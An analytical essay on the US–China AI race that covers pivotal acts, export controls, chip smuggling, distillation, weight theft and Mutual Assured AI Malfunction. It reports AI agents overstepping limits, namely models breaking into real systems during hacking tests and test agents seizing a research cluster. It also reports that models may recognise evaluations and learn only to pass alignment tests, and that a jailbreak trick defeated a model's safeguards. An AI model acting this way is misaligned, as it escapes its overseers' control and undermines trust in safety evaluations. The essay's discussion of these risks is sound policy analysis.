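Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the necessary step a "pivotal act". His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* describes it as a large task, done with the help of an aligned AI, that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is an AI that melts all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He does not recommend this and uses it only to show roughly how much power such an act would take.

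Yudkowsky also argues that no act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to stop everyone else. This is a difficulty for safe-by-construction AI. Bengio's Scientist AI, for example, could help people find security holes or give governments better evidence of danger, but these would contribute to a long effort by many people. For it to carry out a single decisive act, someone would have to turn it into an agent, and much of the argument for its safety would no longer apply.

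The researcher Andrew Critch raised a different objection in 2022. If a company plans to shut down its competitors by force, those competitors have good reason to distrust it and to hurry. The plan can therefore make the race worse long before anyone can carry it out.

A winner has gentler options. It could try to stay permanently ahead, so that a stronger safe system could counter any dangerous one, or it could concentrate on defence. Staying ahead works only while the lead lasts, and engineered viruses are much harder to defend against than hackers.

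Whatever the winner does, six things have to go right:

- Its lead is real and lasts long enough to use.
- Its own AI is safe.
- It has time to work on safety, and spends that time on safety.
- It has some way to constrain everyone else.
- The losing side does not attack first.
- The winner does not abuse its power.

If each of the six conditions had an 80% chance of being met and they were independent, the chance of meeting all six would be about 26%. At 90% each, it would be 53%. They are not independent, though, and partial success could still be worth having. A bigger problem is that some of the conditions conflict. For example, a longer lead allows more time for safety work, but it also gives the losing side more reason to attack.

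### How long would a lead last?

In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that electricity, cars and computers made a few inventors and companies rich but hardly changed the balance of power, and every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. He thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, where a country two years behind just has a slightly worse version.

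The exception, Alexander says, is a very fast takeoff, in which AI improves itself so quickly that a country six months behind ends up centuries behind. But nobody would then have time to correct the AI between versions, so he expects the winner to lose control of it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) similarly argues that an AI able to overpower every army would be a catastrophe if it escaped control, and that the sudden jump in ability needed to get so far ahead would also make the AI hard to control.

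This is a strong argument against people who want a decisive victory and aren't worried about alignment. It is weaker against Anthropic's position, because a lead can be useful without being decisive. When Anthropic gave selected partners its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to look for the same bugs.

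The present lead of a few months is much shorter than these plans require. American companies' unreleased models may extend it, but Chinese companies may have unreleased models too. At Aschenbrenner's rate of a century of military progress in a decade, a lead of two or three years would equal 20–30 years of ordinary progress, about the gap between the two sides in the Gulf War. A three-month lead would equal two and a half years. He adds that months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, so his case that a narrow lead could be enough depends on the fast takeoff that worries Alexander.

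Even a large advantage in AI ability takes time to turn into military power, because weapons such as drones still have to be built. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that armies need large numbers of weapons and that progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

America's advantage in computing power is the best reason to expect its lead to grow. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones despite this shortage. Anthropic attributes this largely to smuggled chips, rented foreign data centres and "distillation" (training a model on the outputs of a better one).

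Theft could erase the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, where the fifth can keep out the best-funded state hackers. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. Aschenbrenner also warned that without much better security, China could steal the winning model.

### Can the leader show that its AI is safe?

A careless winner could cause the disaster that winning was supposed to prevent. So the careful side needs a safe AI, and it needs to know the AI is safe before relying on it to protect everyone.

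Anthropic has let outsiders check its claims. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, it argued that severe hidden misalignment in its models was very unlikely. Writing for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

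Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block publication but removed nothing. The finding is a serious problem for the plan to win, because limited ability is the one source of safety that a winner must give up in order to constrain every rival.

Better tests may not come quickly. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that dangerous tendencies may appear suddenly as models grow. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment test, it is hard to know whether training has only taught it to pass.

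Competition also gives developers a reason to withhold evidence. METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but a company that withholds evidence to protect its lead has to ask everyone else to take much of its safety case on trust.

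METR has found weaknesses in other parts of Anthropic's case. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that the company's February report did not adequately support the conclusion that catastrophic risk from AI doing research was very low. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

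Developers can also be slow to notice their own accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic did not find one of the break-ins, which happened in January, until August. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

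This shows that even a developer that publishes risk reports and invites reviewers cannot yet give convincing evidence that a much stronger model would be safe. It does not show that Anthropic's models are dangerous. A design like Scientist AI might eventually provide convincing evidence of safety.

### Would the leader spend its lead on safety?

A lead helps with safety only if the leader is willing to use it up. Aschenbrenner's six-month delay would use up the entire current gap between American and Chinese models on most measures. If the lead were 12–24 months, Anthropic's figure, the same delay would leave 6–18 months.

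The leading American companies are also close to one another in the race. A company that stops for six months may keep its country's lead over China but lose its own place to an American competitor. The companies would have to slow down together for the national lead to give them time. Amodei proposed something like this in September 2026, but only as far as the American lead allows.

Supporters of racing answer that going fast helps safety research, because researchers learn more from studying advanced models and can use them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this is partly right. But if development goes twice as fast, each generation of models is in use for half as long before a stronger one replaces it, so researchers get less help from AI at each level of ability. They add that a test for danger is of little use to a developer who can't risk stopping when the test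 finds some. OpenAI once planned to build an AI that would do alignment research, and promised the team working on it 20% of the company's computing power. It disbanded the team in 2024, and reporters found that it had not kept the promise.

Some of the work cannot go much faster. AI may help write a law or suggest a compromise between two governments, but people still have to debate and agree to it.

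### How would the winner constrain everyone else?

Aschenbrenner's model is the nuclear bargain in which the United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they promised not to build bombs. American military power backed the bargain. Anthropic likewise expects a large lead to give the United States leverage, because other countries will want access to the best AI.

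The history is less encouraging than this suggests. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from testing a bomb in 1949. The main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, opened for signature in 1968, was a joint effort with the Soviet Union, which by then had thousands of them. The nuclear case is good evidence that powerful countries can restrain weaker ones, but not that a winner can restrain its main rival.

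Rendall and colleagues make a related criticism of Aschenbrenner. They write that he assumes the United States could either frighten China into accepting its safety rules or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses. A government with nuclear weapons might refuse the rules, and trying to overthrow it could start the war everyone wants to avoid.

Even complete success against China would leave other dangers. Criminals would still have the open-weight models they had already downloaded, and the winning country would still have to regulate its own companies. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, came from one of the leading American AI companies.

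### Would the losing side attack first?

Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and ask what a rival would do if it believed this too. It might bomb data centres or chip factories, or damage them with cyberattacks. A limited attack would risk nuclear war, but the rival would expect permanent defeat if it waited.

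They see three ways the leader might avoid an attack, each with a problem. The rival might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then it would not be racing. The leader might keep its project secret, but a project that size uses enormous amounts of electricity and equipment, and even the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had Soviet spies inside it. Or the rival might hold off because it still expects to win, but then the race is close and the leader has no time to spare for safety. The trap in the paper's title is that a lead comfortable enough to make racing safer would also make an attack more likely.

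Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late. It is also hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over computers that appear harmless. But they note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims.

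A modest lead that nobody thought decisive would give a rival much less reason to attack, but it would not give the leading country the power to constrain others. Bauschard (2026) warns in *The Race to What?* that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it is running out of time to act. The more convincingly Americans argue that their AI will dominate the world, the more reason China has to act before that happens.

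### Who would control the winner?

An AI that could overpower other countries could also overpower the citizens of its own country. Katzke and Futerman argue that it would make a coup much easier for the few people in charge of it, whether in a company or a government. Anthropic notes that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI could remove this need. The same need protects democracies, because a president who wants to stay in power illegally depends on soldiers and officials to obey him, and many may refuse.

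Building the AI to refuse illegal orders would help, but someone has to decide what it should refuse and make sure nobody secretly changes the rules. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a country could do this properly during a race, because the work would be rushed and secret. Safety from misalignment would only make the AI a more reliable tool for an operator who wants too much power.

Alexander is less worried. He thinks a technology powerful enough to rule the world would create so much wealth that rulers would have little reason to oppress anyone. He expects almost any leader who isn't a sadist to let people enjoy that wealth, so the difference between an American and a Chinese victory matters less to him than whether humanity survives. This seems too optimistic. Some rulers persecute people over religion or loyalty, and more wealth would not remove those motives. But if he is right, his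 argument weakens the case for racing, since losing to China would not be so terrible.

### Is there a race to win?

On her blog worldspiritsockpuppet, Katja Grace also illustrates her argument that rushing can be the losing move by comparing AI companies to cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. Each horse may hold treasure or enemy soldiers. Seeing another city pull one in is not a good enough reason to bring in the biggest horse you can find.

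It is also unclear whether China's government is racing towards superintelligence. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no such race had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI and researchers still moved between countries. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still found no clear sign that China was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Anthropic, however, says Beijing is determined to lead, and points to the tens of billions of dollars it has put into AI and chips.

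Both could be right. China may be competing hard to use AI in its factories and its army without staking everything on superintelligence. In that case, an American rush to superintelligence could lead it to do so, much as the United States hurried to build missiles in the late 1950s because it wrongly believed the Soviets were ahead.

### Would a rival's victory be worse?

The best reply to all these doubts is that somebody may win anyway, and even if an American victory would be dangerous, a Chinese one could be worse. Bauschard quotes Amodei's view that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that if they avoided them, China could dominate the democracies militarily.

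There is evidence for both parts of this. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. China's surveillance of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang shows how its government might use more powerful AI. But the DeepSeek model dates from 2025, and safeguards against malicious users are weak evidence of whether a developer could control a superintelligence.

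Katzke and Futerman show how a government could reasonably decide to race. Suppose American leaders think there is a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence. If they don't build it, they think there is a 20% chance that China will, which they consider just as bad. Building it then looks like the better choice to them, even though it carries a 10% risk of human extinction.

That choice could change if the leaders considered what they had left out. If building also carried an 8% risk of war and an 8% risk that someone at home seized power, and the three risks were independent, the total chance of disaster would be about 24%, and holding back would be better. It would also be better if American restraint reduced the chance of China building superintelligence from 20% to 5%. The numbers are only illustrations, but they show why leaders need to know how likely a rival's victory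 is if they hold back, as well as that it would be worse.

Critics of racing disagree about how strong the case against it is. In Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back while the other races. A state should then hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that the other will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum arrive at 3, 1, 3 and 0 for the same outcomes. With those numbers, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Their case against racing therefore also depends on the claim that a state can make its rival less likely to race by showing restraint, offering to cooperate or threatening to respond.

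The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. Katzke and Futerman say that a country can keep a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race if it were certain that its rival would race regardless, but they think no government can be certain of that.

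## Can hostile developers be slowed down?

Governments can slow a hostile developer that needs large numbers of advanced chips, but so far they seem to have gained only months. American export controls have left Chinese companies with much less computing power than their American rivals. Chinese models have stayed close behind anyway, partly because their makers smuggled chips, rented others abroad, and trained their models on the answers of American ones. In the autumn of 2026, the US government and American AI companies acted against the renting and copying, so the controls will soon face their hardest test yet.

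### How chip controls work

Chung writes in *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race* that the United States and its allies control virtually every critical step in making and using AI chips. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC uses those machines in Taiwan to make chips that Nvidia designs in California. The chips need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from South Korea. Other companies build the chips into servers, which data centres use or rent out.

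A government can intervene at any of these steps. Blocking a shipment of chips deprives the rival of those chips at once. Blocking the sale of a chipmaking machine may make no difference for a year or more, but then deprives the rival of every chip the machine would have made. The United States does both. It also claims authority over many goods that foreign companies make with American technology, so its rules apply to TSMC as well as Nvidia.

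The Biden administration introduced the main export controls in October 2022 and expanded them in October 2023 and December 2024, according to ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for China, such as the H20, that stayed within the limits. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025, then reversed that decision and later licensed sales of a better chip, the H200. It also refused to enforce worldwide licensing rules for AI chips that the Biden administration had issued in its last days.

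Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an Nvidia chip could legally rent one in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any overseas data centre that provides a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres already doing this have 90 days to get a licence. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence too, because officials think smugglers are likely to move them on from there.

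The rule's limit is 12 million units of processing performance, added up across linked data centres, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. Frontier training runs use tens of thousands of chips. The rule therefore makes it very hard to train a frontier model on rented chips without permission, but a smaller user can stay below the limit.

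### Smuggled chips and rented ones

*No Red Flags*, an article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that restricted Nvidia chips that together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If each chip uses 1.5–2 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, that would be 750,000 to a million chips.

Some of the evidence of smuggling is in public trade statistics. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending there. This gap doesn't necessarily indicate smuggling, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it first ships them, and many of the servers are ordinary ones that anyone may sell to China. Prices are stronger evidence, since servers that passed through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000–450,000 each on average, which is what a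 server full of AI chips costs. This is good evidence that smuggling was common, but the estimated total depends on SemiAnalysis's private data, which outsiders can't check.

Renting computing power became more common after the United States cracked down on chip smuggling in late 2025. The Chinese developer Moonshot got the vast majority of its Nvidia computing power from data centres outside China and relied on it to train Kimi K3, according to reporting by The Information that Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI*. Moonshot has dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks paused loans for related projects.

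The November rule quickly changed what companies did, even before its deadline for existing data centres. But it leaves a gap, because Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out.

### How far behind has this left China?

The United States has a large lead over China in AI chips. In a paper for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, Feith estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, and thinks they could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Chung estimates that the United States has about ten times as many advanced AI chips as China.

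The gap in models is much smaller. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) rated the leading democracies as dominant in chips and cloud computing but level with China in AI models. In internal discussions in October, researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek estimated that Chinese models were about three to six months behind. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of seven months since 2023, so there is no clear sign that Chinese models have fallen further behind under the controls.

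If the largest training runs use four times as much computing power each year, a developer with a sixth of its rival's computing power would be almost 16 months behind, and one with a twelfth would be almost 22 months behind. Chinese developers trail by less than this for several reasons. American companies divide their chips among competing projects and need many of them to serve customers. New methods also spread through published research and job changes, and a developer can save a great deal of work by copying a better model's answers.

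Nobody knows how good Chinese models would be if their makers could have bought all the chips they wanted, so we can't conclude that the controls have done nothing. Anthropic reports that leading Chinese developers name computing power as a chief constraint and blame the controls for it. It also reports that an executive at one large Chinese cloud company called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Anthropic wants tighter controls and chose the quotations, but these executives had little reason to make American policy look effective.

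### Rhodium's two scenarios

How much the controls matter from now on depends on whether the United States enforces them. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, compares two directions President Trump could take after what it calls a month of "intelligence leaks, scandal, and power struggle".

That phrase refers to events in a hypothetical scenario. On 3 November the Democrats win the midterm elections, partly by attacking the influence of large technology companies. Within a week, leaks reveal that the head of a fictional American chipmaker had an affair with an executive at a foreign company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. The leaks also raise the suspicion that she worked with Chinese intelligence, which two of the president's technology advisers doubt. Press reports then say that the Commerce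 Department paused its investigation after hearing from the chipmaker's chief lawyer. The head of the chipmaker resigns.

In mid-November, days before Trump left to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the government issued the rule on rented chips. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, although export controls are the Commerce Department's job. On 23 November Nvidia's board brought Huang back, and hours later the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

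In Rhodium's first scenario, Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent computing power from large American cloud providers. In the second, the government enforces the limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Each figure is the ratio of the computing power installed in the United States to the total available to Chinese companies.

| | 2027 | 2030, if China's own chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
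|---|---|---|---|
| A deal with China | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

In the short run, American policy matters most, but by 2030 China's success in making its own chips matters about as much. For example, strict enforcement leaves the same gap between the two countries if China makes chips well as a deal does if China makes them badly. Goujon and Reynolds, who wrote the note, think the most likely outcome is a muddle between strict enforcement and a deal, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers keep gaining and losing influence.

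If training runs kept growing fourfold a year, the difference between the lowest figure in the table (3 times) and the highest (17 times) would amount to about 15 months of growth. How much that matters depends on recursive self-improvement. Once AI systems do most AI research, a country with more chips also has more researchers, and its lead might compound. Anthropic and others who want tighter controls expect this and think the next few years are the time to act. Huang and his allies expect AI to improve more gradually, in which case a year's lead is useful but not decisive.

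### Distillation

A developer short of chips can save computing power through distillation, which means asking a better model many questions and training its own model on the answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model when the competitor has forbidden it.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In September, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to a single operation by Alibaba, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

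Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made a stronger accusation in a joint advisory that month. They named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If they are right, one of the best Chinese models depended on both rented American chips and data from an American model.

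EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the agencies didn't measure how much distillation helped. The best clue comes from the DeepSeek researchers, who thought the gap between the best American and Chinese models could widen to nine months, from three to six, if they lost access completely. This is an informal guess, reported second-hand, but it comes from people with direct experience. It suggests that stopping distillation might matter as much as doubling the gap in computing power.

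Stopping this copying completely will be hard. The agencies advised American companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they learn, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. According to Parekh, Chinese researchers say that new OpenAI and Anthropic models already give weaker answers to suspicious accounts and leave a statistical fingerprint in their text. Honest customers whom the software wrongly flags would also get worse answers, perhaps without knowing it. Martindale (2026) notes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that a developer can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which the model's maker can hardly prevent.

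Anthropic warns that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The same problem would presumably affect a model that was safe by construction. A rival could train on the answers of Bengio's Scientist AI without adopting its guardrail or its training rules, and might end up with an ordinary agent that had gained some of Scientist AI's skill.

### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights doesn't need to pay for training, so controls on chips hinder him much less. He may also get the model before its developer has released it.

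No well-documented case involves a foreign state stealing a frontier model. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing the company's AI secrets while working with Chinese companies, but the secrets concerned chips and data centres, not model weights. A successful theft by a state's hackers might never become public, so the short list of known cases is only mildly reassuring.

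*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), a study for RAND, listed 38 distinct ways an attacker could get at a model's weights, from bribing staff to compromising suppliers. The Hugging Face incident was also discouraging, since OpenAI's own test agents took full control of one of its research clusters before anyone stopped them.

The American government has mostly left this to the companies. The worldwide licensing system that Trump's officials declined to enforce would also have required licences to export the weights of some closed models. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule removed the category covering those weights. The loss for security is small, because export licensing doesn't prevent theft.

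Better security protects against both foreign states and criminals, and it threatens nobody. It costs money and slows researchers who want to share a model quickly, so a company in a race may put it off. A careful developer should still want better security, whichever strategy it favours.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Export controls and security slow a rival gradually. A government could also damage the rival's project, or threaten to. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that such threats could keep the peace, and calls this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

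The name refers to mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks, because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, the threat is to the AI project instead of the country. If one state makes an aggressive bid for superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project, because they can't accept being at its mercy and can't be sure it will keep the AI under control. Each state expects this, so none makes the attempt. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already in roughly this position, since a large data centre is easy to damage and hard to defend.

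A state trying to slow a hostile developer would start with spying, then might secretly spoil a training run, then openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre or its power supply. Physical attacks on data centres are among the most severe steps it could take.

The threat can keep the peace only if a state expects its bid to fail. If rivals have a 90% chance of noticing the project in time and a 90% chance of stopping it once noticed, the bid succeeds 19% of the time. If the chance of noticing is only 50%, the bid succeeds 55% of the time and may look worth trying. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore want states to make the arrangement more predictable. Governments should explain in advance what they would respond to and how, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. They should build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people. They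 could also allow inspections, partly carried out by AI so that people don't see each other's secrets.

This conflicts with protecting model weights, because strong security that keeps thieves out also stops a rival from seeing that a project is harmless. MAIM also requires each side's projects to stay vulnerable, which a government may find hard to accept after spending hundreds of billions of dollars on them.

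#### Would anyone notice in time?

Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the things states can easily watch, such as chips and data centres, are poor guides to progress. A rival might get much further than expected with a new method and modest hardware, as many people thought DeepSeek had done in early 2025. Progress might also come too fast for anyone to respond.

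Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They think that a serious bid for superintelligence would involve too many people and too much equipment to hide from a capable intelligence service, and that deterrence doesn't need perfect information. Their argument is convincing for the largest projects, particularly while AI companies' security is as weak as it is now. It is less convincing for a project's last few weeks, when AI systems might be doing the work inside a data centre that looks unchanged from outside.

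#### What exactly is forbidden?

A nuclear missile launch is easy to recognise, but AI improves gradually. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney cite unclear red lines as one reason for doubt in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves at great speed.

Recursive self-improvement is probably the best place to draw a line, but the boundary isn't sharp. Rhodium Group describes it as a spectrum, since companies have used AI for years to write code and tune chips. Anthropic's models already seem to be speeding up its research. Banning all such help would forbid what every leading developer now does, but a rule that covers only fully automated research might apply too late.

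Mistakes would be common even with good spies. Suppose that 10 of every 100 large AI projects are real bids for superintelligence, and that spies judge each project correctly 90% of the time. They would identify 9 of the 10 real bids, but also wrongly flag 9 of the 90 harmless projects, so half of the 18 projects targeted for sabotage would be harmless. Inspections would help a great deal, though a state that accepted them would already be partway to an agreement.

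#### Could it start a war?

RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr criticised the plan soon after it appeared, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). They worry that the state under attack would retaliate, and that a state expecting sabotage might attack first. Katzke and Futerman's trap, in which a large lead invites an attack, is the same danger from the leader's side.

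Supporters of MAIM reply that states would try to stop a rival from gaining overwhelming power even if the policy had no name, so it is better to agree in advance on limited ways of doing it. There is historical evidence for both sides. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges without starting a war, but it only delayed the programme. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret effort to build a bomb. Sabotage might likewise turn a visible AI project into several hidden ones.

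MAIM seems more plausible as a description of what frightened governments might do than as a plan anyone should rely on. Its most useful proposals, such as clear warnings and inspections, would be worth adopting even if nobody threatened a data centre. MAIM also does nothing about small groups, because it relies on threats to wreck national projects, and a criminal with a copied model has no data centre worth attacking.

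### What slowing a rival costs

The oldest objection to export controls is that they push the other side to become self-sufficient. William Reinsch, who once ran the US export control system, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls encouraged foreign competitors in industries including night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption. Huawei may be another example. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) recalls that commentators described the first Trump administration's sanctions as a "lethal blow" to the company, but it is now central to China's AI effort.

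Anthropic replies that China was spending heavily on its own chip industry years before the controls. Beijing has also been blocking imports of Nvidia chips and pressing companies to buy Chinese ones, which suggests it doesn't want to stay dependent. So the controls probably speed up a shift to Chinese chips that China wanted anyway. They give Huawei guaranteed customers, but controls on chipmaking machines limit how many chips it can supply. That may be a good trade for a government that expects the decisive years to come soon, but it looks worse if the competition lasts for decades.

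A related objection is that refusing to sell chips gives up leverage. If Chinese companies relied on American chips, the United States could threaten to cut them off in a crisis. This argument is weak for chip sales, because buyers keep the chips they already have. It is stronger for renting, because the owner of a data centre can end access at any time. For this reason Chung, who supports strict controls, would let American cloud companies lease computing power to China. But a Chinese developer could use the chips until it was cut off, and might have finished training by then. The controls also provide some leverage, because governments can offer to lift them in negotiations.

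China can retaliate too. Goujon and colleagues rate China as dominant in the raw materials the technology needs. It answered earlier American controls by restricting rare earth exports, and in September 2026 it warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

The most serious harm from the controls may be the hostility they create. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that they have blocked progress on international safety rules and made conflict over Taiwan more likely. It adds that the companies building China's best models are civilian, with little or no connection to the army. The claim about safety rules goes too far, since China signed a joint declaration on AI safety at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, a year after the first big round of controls. But a government will plausibly be slower to share safety information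 with a country that is openly trying to hold it back.

In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, when two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. If controls raise the lead to 0.4 but also raise the enmity to 0.8, the safety level falls to 0.5 and the chance of disaster rises to 50%. In this model, controls make the race safer only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase the enmity. Nobody has measured enmity on such a scale.

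Of these options, distillation defences and better security are the least provocative. A government may resent losing access to a rival's secrets, but it is hard to call protecting them an act of aggression. Limits on chip sales are more provocative, and attacks on data centres far more so.

### The developers these measures miss

Under export controls, whether a company may buy or rent chips depends mainly on where it has its headquarters. The November rule exempts American companies from its new licence requirement for chips going to the five countries, if exporters report the sales. A careless company in California can therefore buy as many chips as it can afford. It may even find them easier to get, because chips that Nvidia can't sell to China are available to other buyers. Some supporters of controls want to go further, and Chung praises a bill that would make chipmakers meet American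 demand first.

Security doesn't restrain a careless developer either, since it protects the company's models from outsiders but doesn't stop the models from harming people. MAIM could in theory stop a reckless American project, but only if China sabotaged it, and an American government can hardly plan on that. Slowing China might give American companies more room to slow down, but it doesn't make them do so.

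Chip controls also can't stop people from running published weights, but for a different reason. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips, but running a finished one takes perhaps a few dozen at most. A criminal group could run several copies and stay far below the limit of 760 H100s in the rule on rented chips, and that rule applies only to companies from certain countries. A shortage of chips does limit how many copies someone can run at once, so it might make an attack by a state's agents smaller.

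## Can a leading company or country slow down on its own?

A leader can slow down on its own for roughly as long as its lead lasts. For an American AI company, that is a few months at most, because its American rivals are close behind. For the United States as a whole, it might be about a year. That is enough time to improve security and fix known faults, but probably not enough to develop a new kind of frontier AI such as Bengio's Scientist AI.

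### Spending a lead

Suppose a leading developer's nearest rival needs six months to reach the point where the leader is now. If the leader stops and the rival keeps going at the same speed, the leader has six months to work on safety before the rival catches up. If the leader slows to half speed instead, the rival takes 12 months to catch up, but the leader makes six months of ordinary progress in that time, so it still gains only six extra months. In both cases, the total delay equals the leader's original lead.

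Copying can shorten or lengthen the time a leader has before a rival catches up. If the rival steals work that saves it two months, a six-month lead shrinks to four, and if it steals the leader's newest model, the lead disappears. But a rival that depends on copying also slows down when the leader stops, because it soon runs out of new things to copy. If half of its progress came from copying, it would need up to 12 months to catch up instead of six.

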